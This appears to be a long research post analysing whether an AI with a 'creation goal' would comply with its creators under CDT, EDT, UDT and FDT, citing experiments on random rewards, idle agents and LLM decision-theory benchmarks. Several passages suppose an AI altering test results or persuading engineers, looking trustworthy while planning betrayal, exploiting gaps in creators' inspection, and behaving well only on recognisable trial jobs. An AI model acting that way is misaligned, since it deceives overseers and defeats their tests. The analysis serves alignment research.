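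Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It wrote code in 65 percent of its responses, and 60.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 28 percent of the others. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code eventually reached 95.6 percent. When the researchers disabled clipping, the model no longer improved reliably, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

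Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, wrote code in 92.2 percent of its responses but was less accurate when it did. Llama and OLMo models, from two other developers, mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues wrote in their revised abstract of February 2026 that the large gains on Qwen models did not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

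Researchers still disagree about the cause. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful, though clipping does make outputs less varied. They also report gains in Llama models and in QwQ. They propose instead that a strong model gives few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so the training does it little harm. A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8 percent. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

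The size of the gains is also open to question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique that covers this result, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting. Shao and colleagues' own figures partly support this objection. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without training.

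More recent experiments isolate the model's own role. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. The earlier copy got 2.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems right and the later one 13.5 percent. The researchers trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. Training on responses written by the earlier copy raised the earlier copy's score by 0.6 points on average and the later copy's by 4.5. Training on the later copy's responses raised their scores by 2.9 and 13.7 points. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each copy had already learned.

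Chance also mattered a lot. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, one run went from 13.5 to 80 percent, so the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. A copy that started at 20.5 percent accuracy reached 68.5 percent in its best run. When they also removed the instruction, its accuracy never rose above 23 percent.

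None of these models had a creation goal, and higher math scores are not the concern with an AI that has one. The experiments are still relevant to how a designer might try to build such an AI. A reward that contains no information can strengthen habits the model already has, and the designer may not know which habits those are. Only the constant reward left the models unchanged, with all their existing habits.

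### Models left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied those habits when nobody sets a task. He gave six language models a writable memory and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles each, and its final response in each cycle became a private note to itself for the next. The instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want."

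All 18 runs fell into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophized about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning trails, worked out some of its mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code and listed four bugs. In one of its runs, Gemini predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action.

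The models behaved more like an AI that randomly picks a sensible goal and then pursues it than like a random number generator, and most of them strongly favored some goals over others. Part of this consistency may come from the settings, which kept the randomness in the models' outputs so low that three runs of one model are not three independent samples. The settings can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 had the lowest setting and still showed all three patterns.

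The study is weaker evidence about agents with no goal. The same instructions describe the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and require it to choose what to explore, so a model that did nothing would have disobeyed them. The operator also told one Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. A closer test would leave out the request to explore and offer waiting as an ordinary option.

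Szeider also reports that no model requested more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. The lack of requests is mildly informative, since the models could write to the operator at any time. We can infer less from the lack of escape attempts, because the models had no tools for escaping and each run lasted only ten cycles. The models also date from 2025, and Szeider attributes their behavior to training on human writing. An AI built around a creation goal and a separate tie-breaking rule might have no such habits.

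## Whether a non-causal decision theory supplies a motive

An AI's creators may have decided whether to make it by predicting what it would do. Under some decision theories, that gives the AI a reason to do what they hoped for, even though an AI that already exists can't cause its own creation. HonoreDB sets out the reasoning in *You're in Newcomb's Box*.

### Prometheus and his blueprints

In HonoreDB's story, Omega offers a person two boxes with $100 in each. The person may take both boxes or only box B, and the choice will have no further consequences. Omega then reveals that a god called Prometheus created the person from one of a large set of blueprints for human embryos. For each blueprint, Prometheus guessed how the resulting person would choose in this exact situation. He created the people he expected to take only box B and filed the other blueprints away. His guesses were very good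 but not perfect.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes only box B gives up $1,000 and expects a million. Here they give up $100, and box B holds the same amount whatever Prometheus guessed. Only the person's own existence could make up for the loss, and they already exist when Omega starts talking. HonoreDB expected that people who take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem would do the same here, since they know they exist whatever they choose, and that others would take one box and think of themselves as reasoning their way into existence. HonoreDB also allowed that some people would hate to die but wouldn't mind never having lived.

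An AI with a creation goal is a simpler case. Its utility function gives 0 to every history in which nobody creates it, so it is clear how bad never being created would be. It also has no use for the $100.

### The creation goal with 90 percent accuracy

Suppose the creators want an AI that does the work they give it, and they build a design only if they predict it will comply. Their predictions are right 90 percent of the time, for compliant and idle designs alike. A design whose policy is to comply then has a 0.9 chance of being built, while one whose policy is to stay idle has a 0.1 chance, because the creators mistake one idle design in ten for a compliant one.

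For a CDT agent, complying and idling are both worth 1, because its creators have already made it.

An EDT agent also knows that its creators made it. If it stays idle, it learns that they predicted wrongly, but that mistake worked in its favor, and the probability of its creation is still 1. Both options are worth 1 again.

A UDT agent compares policies by its prior, before taking into account that it exists. From there, complying is worth 0.9 and idling 0.1.

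| Decision theory | Value of complying | Value of idling | Motive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EDT, certain of its creation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UDT | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The claim in *The Friendly AI Game* that the AI needs a non-causal decision theory is incomplete. Evidential decision theory is non-causal, but an AI that follows it and knows its own origin also has no reason to act. The AI needs a theory that considers more than the causal effects of actions and doesn't treat the AI's own creation as settled.

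Doubt about its origin can give an EDT agent a motive to comply. The AI from earlier assigns a probability of 0.9 to having creators and 0.1 to having arisen from a freak accident in a computer's memory. Suppose 90 percent of AIs with creators comply, because the creators select for it, but only half of the accidental ones do. If the AI complies, its probability of having creators rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.05), or about 0.94. If it stays idle, the probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05), or about 0.64. The difference, about 0.3, is its motive to comply, whereas the same doubt gave a causal reasoner no motive. The motive disappears once the AI sees convincing proof of its origin.

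### How accurate the creators must be

If the creators are right with probability $q$, the UDT agent's motive to comply is

$$EU(\text{comply}) - EU(\text{idle}) = q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is more than one half. If the creators are 50.1 percent accurate, the motive is only 0.002, but the AI has no other goal to weigh against it, so it complies as reliably as it would with perfectly accurate creators. At exactly 50 percent the options tie again, and below that the AI has a motive to be idle. If the designer has told the AI to count differences under 0.05 as ties, to guard against exotic loopholes, the creators must be more than 52.5 percent accurate.

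Accuracy matters much more once the AI has a rival goal. Suppose training has again left it with a slight liking for paperclips, so that each one adds a millionth to its utility, and that it can make them only if it doesn't comply. For a UDT agent with creators who are 90 percent accurate, complying is worth 0.9, and making $N$ paperclips instead is worth

$$0.1 \times \left(1 + \frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)$$

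The two are equal at 8 million paperclips, so the AI complies unless it could make more. If its creators are 51 percent accurate, it stops complying at about 41,000. The creation goal therefore gives a UDT agent some protection against stray goals, though it gives a causal reasoner none. A plan to make a billion paperclips would still far outweigh the creation goal at either level of accuracy.

### What TDT and FDT imply

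The 2011 entry relies on TDT, which Yudkowsky (2010) presents in *Timeless Decision Theory*. If the creators worked through the AI's reasoning before they built it, their prediction would also have produced the output "idle", which connects the AI's choice to its creation.

It doesn't settle what the AI should do with its knowledge that it exists. If the AI takes that knowledge into account before comparing outputs, its creation is certain and both outputs are worth 1. If it compares outputs over the whole history, starting before its creators decided, they are worth 0.9 and 0.1. The entry's prediction is right only if TDT works the second way. At least one reader understood TDT that way, since a commenter on HonoreDB's essay later decided that people should take one box even when both are transparent, and partly credited Yudkowsky's paper.

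As Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an FDT agent evaluates each option by what would be the case if FDT recommended it. Even if the agent can see a million dollars in a transparent box, it leaves that fact out of the calculation and considers what the box would contain under each supposition. The AI leaves out its own existence in the same way and considers what its creators would have done if FDT recommended idling. If they predicted its behavior by working through FDT, it gets the same 0.9 and 0.1 as the UDT agent.

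Schwarz doubts that this question has a clear answer. FDT is a mathematical function, so if it in fact recommends complying, supposing that it recommends idling is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. By the ordinary rules of mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, including that the creators built the AI and that they didn't. Schwarz reports that FDT's proponents themselves treat the calculation of these probabilities as the main open question. He also wonders why they don't have the agent make the more modest supposition that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option here. That would be enough for the creation goal, provided the AI didn't also hold its existence fixed, since the creators sort designs by that trait.

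### A causal reasoner that may be a simulation

In one situation, even a causal reasoner with a creation goal has a motive to comply. The idea comes from Aaronson's solution to Newcomb's problem. He argues that a predictor could reliably forecast someone's choice only by running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a copy of them. A person in front of the boxes then can't know whether they are the original or the copy. If they are the copy, their choice affects what goes into the box through ordinary causation. They can therefore take one box without believing that the present affects the past.

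A commenter named Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to predict one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people could base the choice on any memory or feeling, so whoever can always predict the choice can predict everything else about them. That may be true of a perfect predictor and a person trying to be unpredictable, but it is less convincing for creators who predict the AI's choice with 90 percent accuracy, which they might manage by reading its code.

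Suppose the creators do run a copy, though. They start the AI once on a test machine. If the copy complies, there is a 0.9 chance that they will build the real machine, and if it stays idle, the chance is 0.1. The AI can't tell which of the two it is and gives each a probability of 0.5. "Created" in its utility function refers to the real machine. For a CDT agent,

$$EU(\text{comply}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$$

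$$EU(\text{idle}) = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$$

This gives it a motive of 0.4 to comply. If it thought it had only a 1 percent chance of being the copy, the motive would be 0.008, which is still enough for an agent with no other goal. A non-causal decision theory is therefore not strictly necessary either.

The result depends on what "created" refers to.

| What "created" refers to | Value of complying | Value of idling |
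|---|---|---|
| The real machine | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Whichever system is doing the reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| The program, on any machine | 1 | 1 |

If the goal is about whichever system is doing the reasoning, the copy has already achieved it, because someone created the copy too. If the goal is about the program, the test run counts as creating the program. Aaronson relies on something like the first row when he tells another commenter that a simulated person's goal is, by assumption, still to maximize the real person's earnings.

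If a copy's goal is about the real machine, its real counterpart's creation is still in the future, so the copy has the same motives as the AI that wanted a bell to ring at noon. It would gain 0.1 by raising the chance of that creation from 0.9 to 1, perhaps by persuading an engineer or altering the test results. So a goal about the first time a particular computer ran a particular program, which looked safe earlier, is safe for a causal reasoner only if the AI is sure it is running on that computer.

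### "I already exist"

Many of HonoreDB's readers thought that Prometheus should not influence the choice. One pointed out that embryos can't think, so anyone able to consider the problem has already passed his filter and can safely take both boxes. ArisKatsaris imagined a Prometheus who creates only people he predicts will choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If he is right 99.99 percent of the time, about ten thousand people will choose mutilation for each one who takes the money. ArisKatsaris would still take the money, because he already knows which kind of person he is. Another commenter imagined a mother who had a child only because she was 99.9 percent certain that it would support the Boston Celtics, and thought it absurd that the child should have to support them in order to have existed.

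The usual reply is that the same argument would justify taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where people who do that mostly find the million missing. But the cases differ, because people who find the box empty can regret the kind of person they are, while the people Prometheus rejected do not exist and so cannot regret anything. Among the people who do exist in the Prometheus case, those who take both boxes have $200 and those who take one have $100.

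Whether a policy does well therefore depends on whom one counts. One commenter said that total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, would want to take one box, and average utilitarians would want to take two. The creation goal has the same ambiguity. Among AIs that exist, compliant and idle ones do equally well, since each has a utility of 1. Among all the designs the creators considered, compliant ones average 0.9 and idle ones 0.1. A UDT agent by definition compares all the designs considered, while I-already-exist arguments in effect compare only the AIs that exist.

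Some of the comments defend the UDT agent's choice. One commenter called it dangerous to update on one's own existence, because no version of the agent could ever make the opposite update, so the updates can't balance out. Another first thought that UDT counts only copies of the agent that face the decision, which would favor taking both boxes because people who never existed don't face it. This commenter later reconsidered, because in other possible worlds Prometheus is deciding whether to create this person based on what this policy would do, so the policy affects those worlds too. That seems to be the better reading, since a UDT agent judges a policy by everything that depends on it.

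An acausal trade is a deal between agents that can't affect or communicate with each other, where each does its part because of what it can infer about the other. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, accepts the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but denies that it extends to one's own existence. An agent that expects to meet problems like Newcomb's will gain by changing its decision theory in advance, but it can't do that before it exists. He imagines Omega revealing that a person had a 50 percent chance of being born with different and stupid values. That person would gain nothing by now serving those values in part. He compares such a deal to insurance against never existing, which no one can take out in time.

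Armstrong makes an exception for agents that don't know whether they are the real agent or a simulation run beforehand. He once thought it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates an agent or forecasts its choice in some other way. He now thinks the creators' method of prediction matters as well as their accuracy.

His argument is about whether an existing agent would have a reason to adopt a theory like UDT. It doesn't show that an AI already using UDT, however it came to do so, would lack a motive to comply, because that AI would calculate that complying is worth 0.8 more than idling.

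### Evolution as the creator

HonoreDB told the Prometheus story partly to show people who take one box in Newcomb's problem that their reasoning leads to an unwelcome conclusion. Their real creator was evolution, which HonoreDB calls Azathoth. If box B is full because they are going to leave box A behind, then in the same sense they exist because they are going to have many children. They would then be obliged to put some effort into having children, even where that conflicts with morality. HonoreDB advised them to weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they value. HonoreDB disliked the conclusion and asked readers to refute it.

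Several people replied that evolution doesn't predict anything. It preserves the genes of ancestors who reproduced, and staying childless today doesn't undo that. HonoreDB wasn't convinced that the lack of foresight matters, and described a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega doesn't predict the player's choice. Omega instead finds the past player who most resembles the current one, and fills box B if that past player took only one box. HonoreDB thought the current player should still take one box.

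A commenter tried to separate the cases with a calculation that treats a person's parents as the player most similar to them. In it, children make the same choice as their parents 95 percent of the time, but parents who take both boxes have no children. Anyone who exists therefore knows that their parents took one box and that box B is full, so they can take both boxes. HonoreDB answered that this is the same "I already exist" argument, and that it would also lead people to take both boxes in every transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

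A better answer is to deny that the person's decision has anything to do with the ancestors' decisions. This is easier to see in Yudkowsky's imaginary medical study, where people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses.

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum chewers die more often overall, because most of them have the gene. But chewing gum lowers the risk whether or not someone has the gene, so the sensible choice is to chew. TDT agrees with CDT here, although it agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two kinds of problem by whether a causal reasoner would want to commit itself in advance. In Newcomb's problem it would, because the predictor would notice the commitment and fill the box. Committing to avoid gum would achieve nothing, because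 it wouldn't change whether the reasoner has the gene.

One commenter compared evolution to the smoking lesion, a standard decision problem in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Having many children would be good evidence that a person has genes that helped their ancestors reproduce, but it wouldn't give them those genes. Another commenter objected that a lesion produces only an urge, while genes might shape the whole process of deciding. If a person's ancestors used the same process, a different decision now would mean that the ancestors had decided differently too.

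The smoking lesion still seems to be the closer comparison. The ancestors didn't decide to have children by reasoning about Newcomb's problem, so there is little reason to think their decisions would match a conclusion that someone reaches by such reasoning now. One comment adds that this kind of control over the past comes from not knowing what happened, so people have less of it as they learn more about their ancestors from sources other than their own choices.

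This matters for the creation goal because creators can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates the link that FDT requires with a calculator. Someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42 has done the same addition as the calculator, so the prediction and the answer both depend on the same function. Now suppose the creators never examine the AI's reasoning and build it because 90 percent of the systems designed in its laboratory comply. Their accuracy is the same as before, but an FDT agent has no motive to comply, because their prediction doesn't depend on what its decision procedure outputs.

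In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher MacAskill makes a related complaint that FDT agents fail to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though getting that problem right is one of the main reasons for the theory. He also objects that FDT's recommendations have implausible discontinuities. These are practical worries for a designer who wants a dependable motive, because the motive could vanish if the creators changed their methods, even if their accuracy stayed the same.

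### Misery, bombs and the cost of complying

Schwarz also has a counterexample about existence, called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there would be a significant chance that the man wouldn't exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So FDT recommends having children.

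Suppose a happy, childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 6, and never existing 0. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would have had only a 50 percent chance of existing. An FDT agent therefore values childlessness at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and chooses to have children, which is worth 6. A CDT agent compares 10 with 6 and stays childless. Every FDT agent who actually faces this choice ends up worse off than a CDT agent would, and Schwarz counts this against FDT.

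In the comments, a defender of FDT asked why the father, and the grandfather before him, had children if it made them miserable too. The defender argued that if every ancestor followed FDT and existed only because the one before had chosen to have children, the chain could never have started, so no FDT agent could face this choice. Schwarz replied that his cases all leave room for error, so nothing in them is impossible. He added that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

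Others accept the result. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* holds that agents who maximize expected value would have the children. People also dispute whether the case is fair. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* sides with Schwarz, arguing that people sometimes won't benefit from being rational in a world rigged to give rational people worse results.

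In Bomb, MacAskill's best-known counterexample to FDT, a person must take one of two open boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the person would take the right box, and it is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent takes the left box even though it will die, because agents who choose that way almost always find no bomb and save $100. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* counts this in the theory's favor, because so many agents save $100 for each one who dies. MacAskill thinks it can't be right to choose an option that is certainly worse.

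Both counterexamples depend on the agent giving up something valuable, but an AI with a pure creation goal gives up nothing by complying. Its life can't be miserable by its own standards, and if it discovers that its creators predicted wrongly, it still values complying and idling equally. So even someone who finds FDT's advice absurd in these cases has less reason to object to it for such an AI. The Procreation case supports the 2011 proposal in one respect, because the objection works only if an FDT agent treats its own existence as something its choice can secure.

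According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the two sides have reached an impasse over their intuitions, which can be resolved by understanding theories like FDT as being about commitment. That reading suits the creation goal fairly well. The AI can't commit itself to anything before it exists, but its creators can build it to act as if it had. For this, they only need the AI to follow FDT, whether or not FDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

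### A barrier to acausal trade

The motive can also be removed without changing the AI's decision theory. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong looks for a way to stop AIs from making acausal deals, because some of his other safety proposals require AIs to work against each other. In his example, two AIs can't affect each other. Clippy values only paperclips, and Stapley values only staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They are identical apart from their goals and locations, so both reason that they will make the same kind of choice. They therefore cooperate by making each other's items, and each gets ten of what it values instead of one.

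Armstrong then supposes that some event $X$ turns Clippy on. It is almost certain to happen, but there is a tiny chance that it won't. If $p$ is the number of paperclips, he replaces Clippy's utility function with

$$p' = p - E(p \mid \text{not } X)$$

The new term is the number of paperclips Clippy would expect if nothing had turned it on. If both AIs cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips whether or not Clippy is on, because Stapley can't tell which is the case. Clippy's corrected utility is then 10 − 10 = 0. If both make their own items, there is one paperclip when Clippy is on and none when it is off, so the corrected utility is 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley's goal is corrected in the same way, each AI makes its own item instead of trading.

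Whether this formula removes the motive from a creation goal again depends on what "created" means. If it means "turned on", the histories without $X$ have utility 0, so the formula subtracts nothing. A UDT agent still gets 0.9 for complying and 0.1 for idling, apart from the tiny chance of a fault. If it means "written", and $X$ is only the power switch working properly, a fault doesn't affect whether the creators wrote the program, because they wrote it first. The corrected value is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for a compliant policy and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for an idle one.

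One commenter roughly paraphrased the barrier as valuing only what happens given that one exists. A designer could build that in directly by having the AI leave out every history in which nobody created it. For any policy $\pi$, its value would then be

$$E(U \mid C, \pi) = 1$$

because $U$ is 1 in every history that remains. Creators who are right 90 percent of the time, or even all the time, no longer make any difference. Complying and idling are tied for the UDT agent too, and its tie-breaking rule decides what it does.

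## Whether that motive would serve the creators

HonoreDB hoped this motive would make an AI want to fulfill its creators' intentions. For that to work, the AI must follow a theory like UDT, and the creators' decision to build it must have depended on what it would do. The creators must also have chosen it for the behavior they actually want, and nobody else can have more influence over it.

### What the sandbox is supposed to teach

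To work out a decision theory in its sandbox, the AI presumably has to try decision problems, see which theory does best, and adopt that theory. Newcomb's problem wouldn't be enough, because EDT and UDT agents both take one box, and an EDT agent that is certain of its origin has no motive to comply. The sandbox needs problems on which EDT and UDT agents choose differently.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
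|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, with the million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| A gene causes both gum chewing and fatal abscesses | Chew | Don't chew | Chew |

Since the AI gains nothing by solving the problems, it would need something like a goal to learn from them, as a user in *The Friendly AI Game* suspected.

The designer could add a score. Suppose each simulated dollar adds a millionth to the AI's utility, so that winning the million is worth as much as having been created. This would give the AI a reason to solve the problems, but the small addition, like the slight liking for paperclips, would determine everything a causal reasoner does. The AI would want more problems, faster computers and control of the program that adds up its winnings. It would also have a motive to stop the designer from removing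 the score when the lessons were over.

Developers could instead keep the score out of the utility function and adjust the AI whenever it scores badly, as in training a neural network. The AI then doesn't have to care about the score, but it's hard to know what the training has taught it. It may learn what UDT recommends without using UDT to make its own decisions.

### Why a causal reasoner would not change itself

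Suppose the AI starts out as a causal reasoner and can rewrite its own program. Becoming a UDT agent and staying as it is are both worth 1 to it, so it has no motive to switch.

A causal reasoner with a different goal sometimes has a motive to switch. For example, an AI might want money and know that Omega will scan its program tonight and offer it the two boxes tomorrow. If it rewrites itself now to take only box B, Omega will see this in the scan and put the million in the box. The AI will then get $999,000 more than if it had stayed a two-boxer. But if Omega scanned it yesterday, rewriting itself can't change what is in the box and would cost it $1,000. So the AI has reason to become an agent that takes only box B if Omega makes its prediction after the rewrite, and both boxes if Omega made it before.

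The creators made their prediction before the AI existed, so this kind of rewrite can't change it. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* makes a similar point with Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard problem in which a driver will take someone stranded in the desert to town only if he expects them to pay on arrival. A hitchhiker who can change their own character while still in the desert should become someone who pays. But someone who appears in town out of nowhere, and only then learns that such a driver brought them, gains nothing by becoming someone who pays, because the ride is over. An AI reasoning about its own creation is in the same position, because it has already been created.

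The AI also has no motive to keep its decision theory. If its tie-breaking rule sometimes rewrites the program at random, it might become a UDT agent. It would then have a reason to stay one, because its creators might have foreseen a policy of dropping UDT and going idle. But a random rewrite could also give it a new goal. Suppose that for every rewrite that produces UDT and leaves the creation goal alone, nine produce a goal about the future that nobody chose and that the AI would protect from further rewriting. The AI then has only a 10 percent chance of ending up as its designers intended.

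### Learning by reward in Newcomb-like problems

Training can change an AI's decision theory whether or not the AI has a motive to change it. The decision theory it learns depends on easily overlooked details of the training problems.

A simple learner can play Newcomb's problem by recording the average payoff of each choice and gradually shifting toward the better one. If it plays thousands of rounds against a predictor that foresees each individual choice, it learns to take one box, because those rounds pay $1,000,000 and the rounds in which it takes both pay $1,000.

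Now suppose the predictor knows only how often the learner takes only box B. If the learner does so 90 percent of the time, the predictor fills box B in a random 90 percent of rounds. Taking only B then pays $900,000 on average and taking both pays $901,000, so the learner shifts toward taking both. The predictor then fills box B less often, but taking both still pays $1,000 more, so the learner keeps shifting until it takes both boxes every time and earns $1,000 a round.

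Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A learner that estimates the value of each action can settle on a policy only if that policy's actions are the best ones when everyone expects the policy. In some Newcomb-like problems, no such policy earns the most reward available.

Teaching a learner to take one box is harder in the transparent version. When the learner can see the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so a learner that scores its choices separately for each thing it sees will learn to take both. To teach it to take one, the developers would have to run each complete policy for many rounds and compare the totals.

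No sandbox can put the AI's own creation at stake, since the AI has to exist before it can practice. The designers could let it control a series of simulated characters, each of which appears only if a simulated Prometheus expects it to take one box. But the AI exists throughout, and its behavior in one round affects which characters it gets in the next through ordinary cause and effect. An AI could master this game and still regard its own creation as settled.

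### Decision theory in current language models

Large language models are trained on a lot of text about Newcomb's problem, so they may have views on decision theory that nobody set out to teach them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes results from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. Of the questions, 407 have objectively correct answers and require reasoning about decision theories, such as working out what one of them recommends. The other 130 ask what the model itself favors.

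More capable models tend to favor EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld and colleagues with first establishing this trend, and reports that Anthropic also found it when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.7.

A creation goal needs a decision theory that treats the AI's own existence as an open question, so a preference for EDT isn't enough. The decision theory researcher Emery Cooper sorted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, after setting aside others with confounded wording. In 13 of them, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer, so Opus was departing from all three. Ordinary EDT differs from both of the other theories in only 2. Most of these departures therefore aren't evidence about whether Opus leans toward updateless reasoning.

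One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion problem. Cooper notes that EDT can recommend smoking there if one accepts the "tickle defense", the argument that a person who feels the urge to smoke already has evidence of the lesion and learns nothing more by smoking. FDT also recommends smoking, but Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), an informal trial, found more uniform answers. All the models it covered took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, the combination FDT recommends. (A "thirder" takes one side in an unrelated puzzle about probability.) The author first ran the questions from an account with personal preferences loaded, then got about the same answers anonymously, and says a proper test would run each model thousands of times. The author gives one possible explanation, that these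 views are common among people who write about decision theory online. If so, the models may be repeating a popular opinion, and it's unclear whether they would act on it.

Kundu and colleagues studied models' choices instead of their opinions by having nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 percent. Without that information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

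Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its games at 80 percent similarity, then less and less as similarity rose further. Each setting had only 10 samples, but the difference between always and never cooperating is too large to be chance.

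The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. They often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to assume what that player would do the rest of the time. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the other player defects whenever it isn't matching the model's choice, the model does better by cooperating when the similarity is above 33 percent. If the other player does the opposite of what the model does in those cases, the threshold is 71 percent. Most of the models made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

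Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. This is a concern for anyone relying on a creation goal, because an AI that infers a connection where none exists might also serve someone who falsely claimed to have made it. The experiment also doesn't test the hardest step, since the other player chooses at the same time as the model, whereas an AI's creators chose before it existed.

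### Whether creators can read the AI's policy

Even an AI that follows FDT or UDT has no motive to comply if its creators would have built it anyway. Soares (2022) argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that a superhuman AI with a good decision theory would cooperate only when that got it more of what it wanted. It would not spare humanity some resources out of a sort of professional courtesy, as people sometimes hope. If it played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would defect, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. Creators who release an AI without understanding it are like the rock, because they would release it whether or not it was going to cooperate.

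Soares grants that people are probably better than chance at telling good designs from bad ones. But a particular AI would care whether its creators could tell from its own code if it would cooperate or betray them, and whether they would have acted on the answer. A neural network has many parts that nobody understands, and an AI that plans to betray its creators has a strong reason to look trustworthy.

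The creators' mistakes also leave traces. A superintelligence could study what they examined and become almost certain they had looked in the wrong place. Soares thinks it could reduce its remaining doubt to below $10^{-24}$, about the chance of 80 coin tosses all coming up heads. He chose that number because one star system is roughly that fraction of the reachable universe's resources. An AI that confident wouldn't give up even one star system to keep its side of a bargain.

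Soares's argument is weaker against the 2011 proposal than against most hopes of this kind. The AI he describes wants paperclips and would have to give some up to keep a bargain, whereas an AI with a pure creation goal gives up nothing by complying. His argument regains its strength if the AI also has the slight liking for paperclips. If compliance raises the chance of creation by only 0.001, because the creators would almost certainly have built the AI anyway, the prospect of about 1,000 paperclips outweighs that increase.

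The traces are a problem even for a pure creation goal. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the creators will examine the part of the program that matters. If they do, they build the AI only if it would comply. Otherwise they build it regardless. The AI can later read their records and find out whether they examined that part.

| Policy | Chance of creation |
|---|---|
| Always comply | 1 |
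| Comply only if the records show that they looked | 1 |
| Never comply | 0.8 |

A UDT agent has a motive of 0.2 to comply with creators who looked. If they didn't look, complying and not complying are tied, so its choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. Careless creators would therefore do better to keep no records, because an AI that couldn't tell whether they had looked would have to comply in both cases.

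An AI can likewise pass a test without complying afterward. Suppose the creators give a copy of the AI 100 trial jobs and build the real AI if the copy does them well. If the AI can tell trial jobs from real ones, working hard on the trials and doing nothing afterward gets it created just as reliably as working hard on everything.

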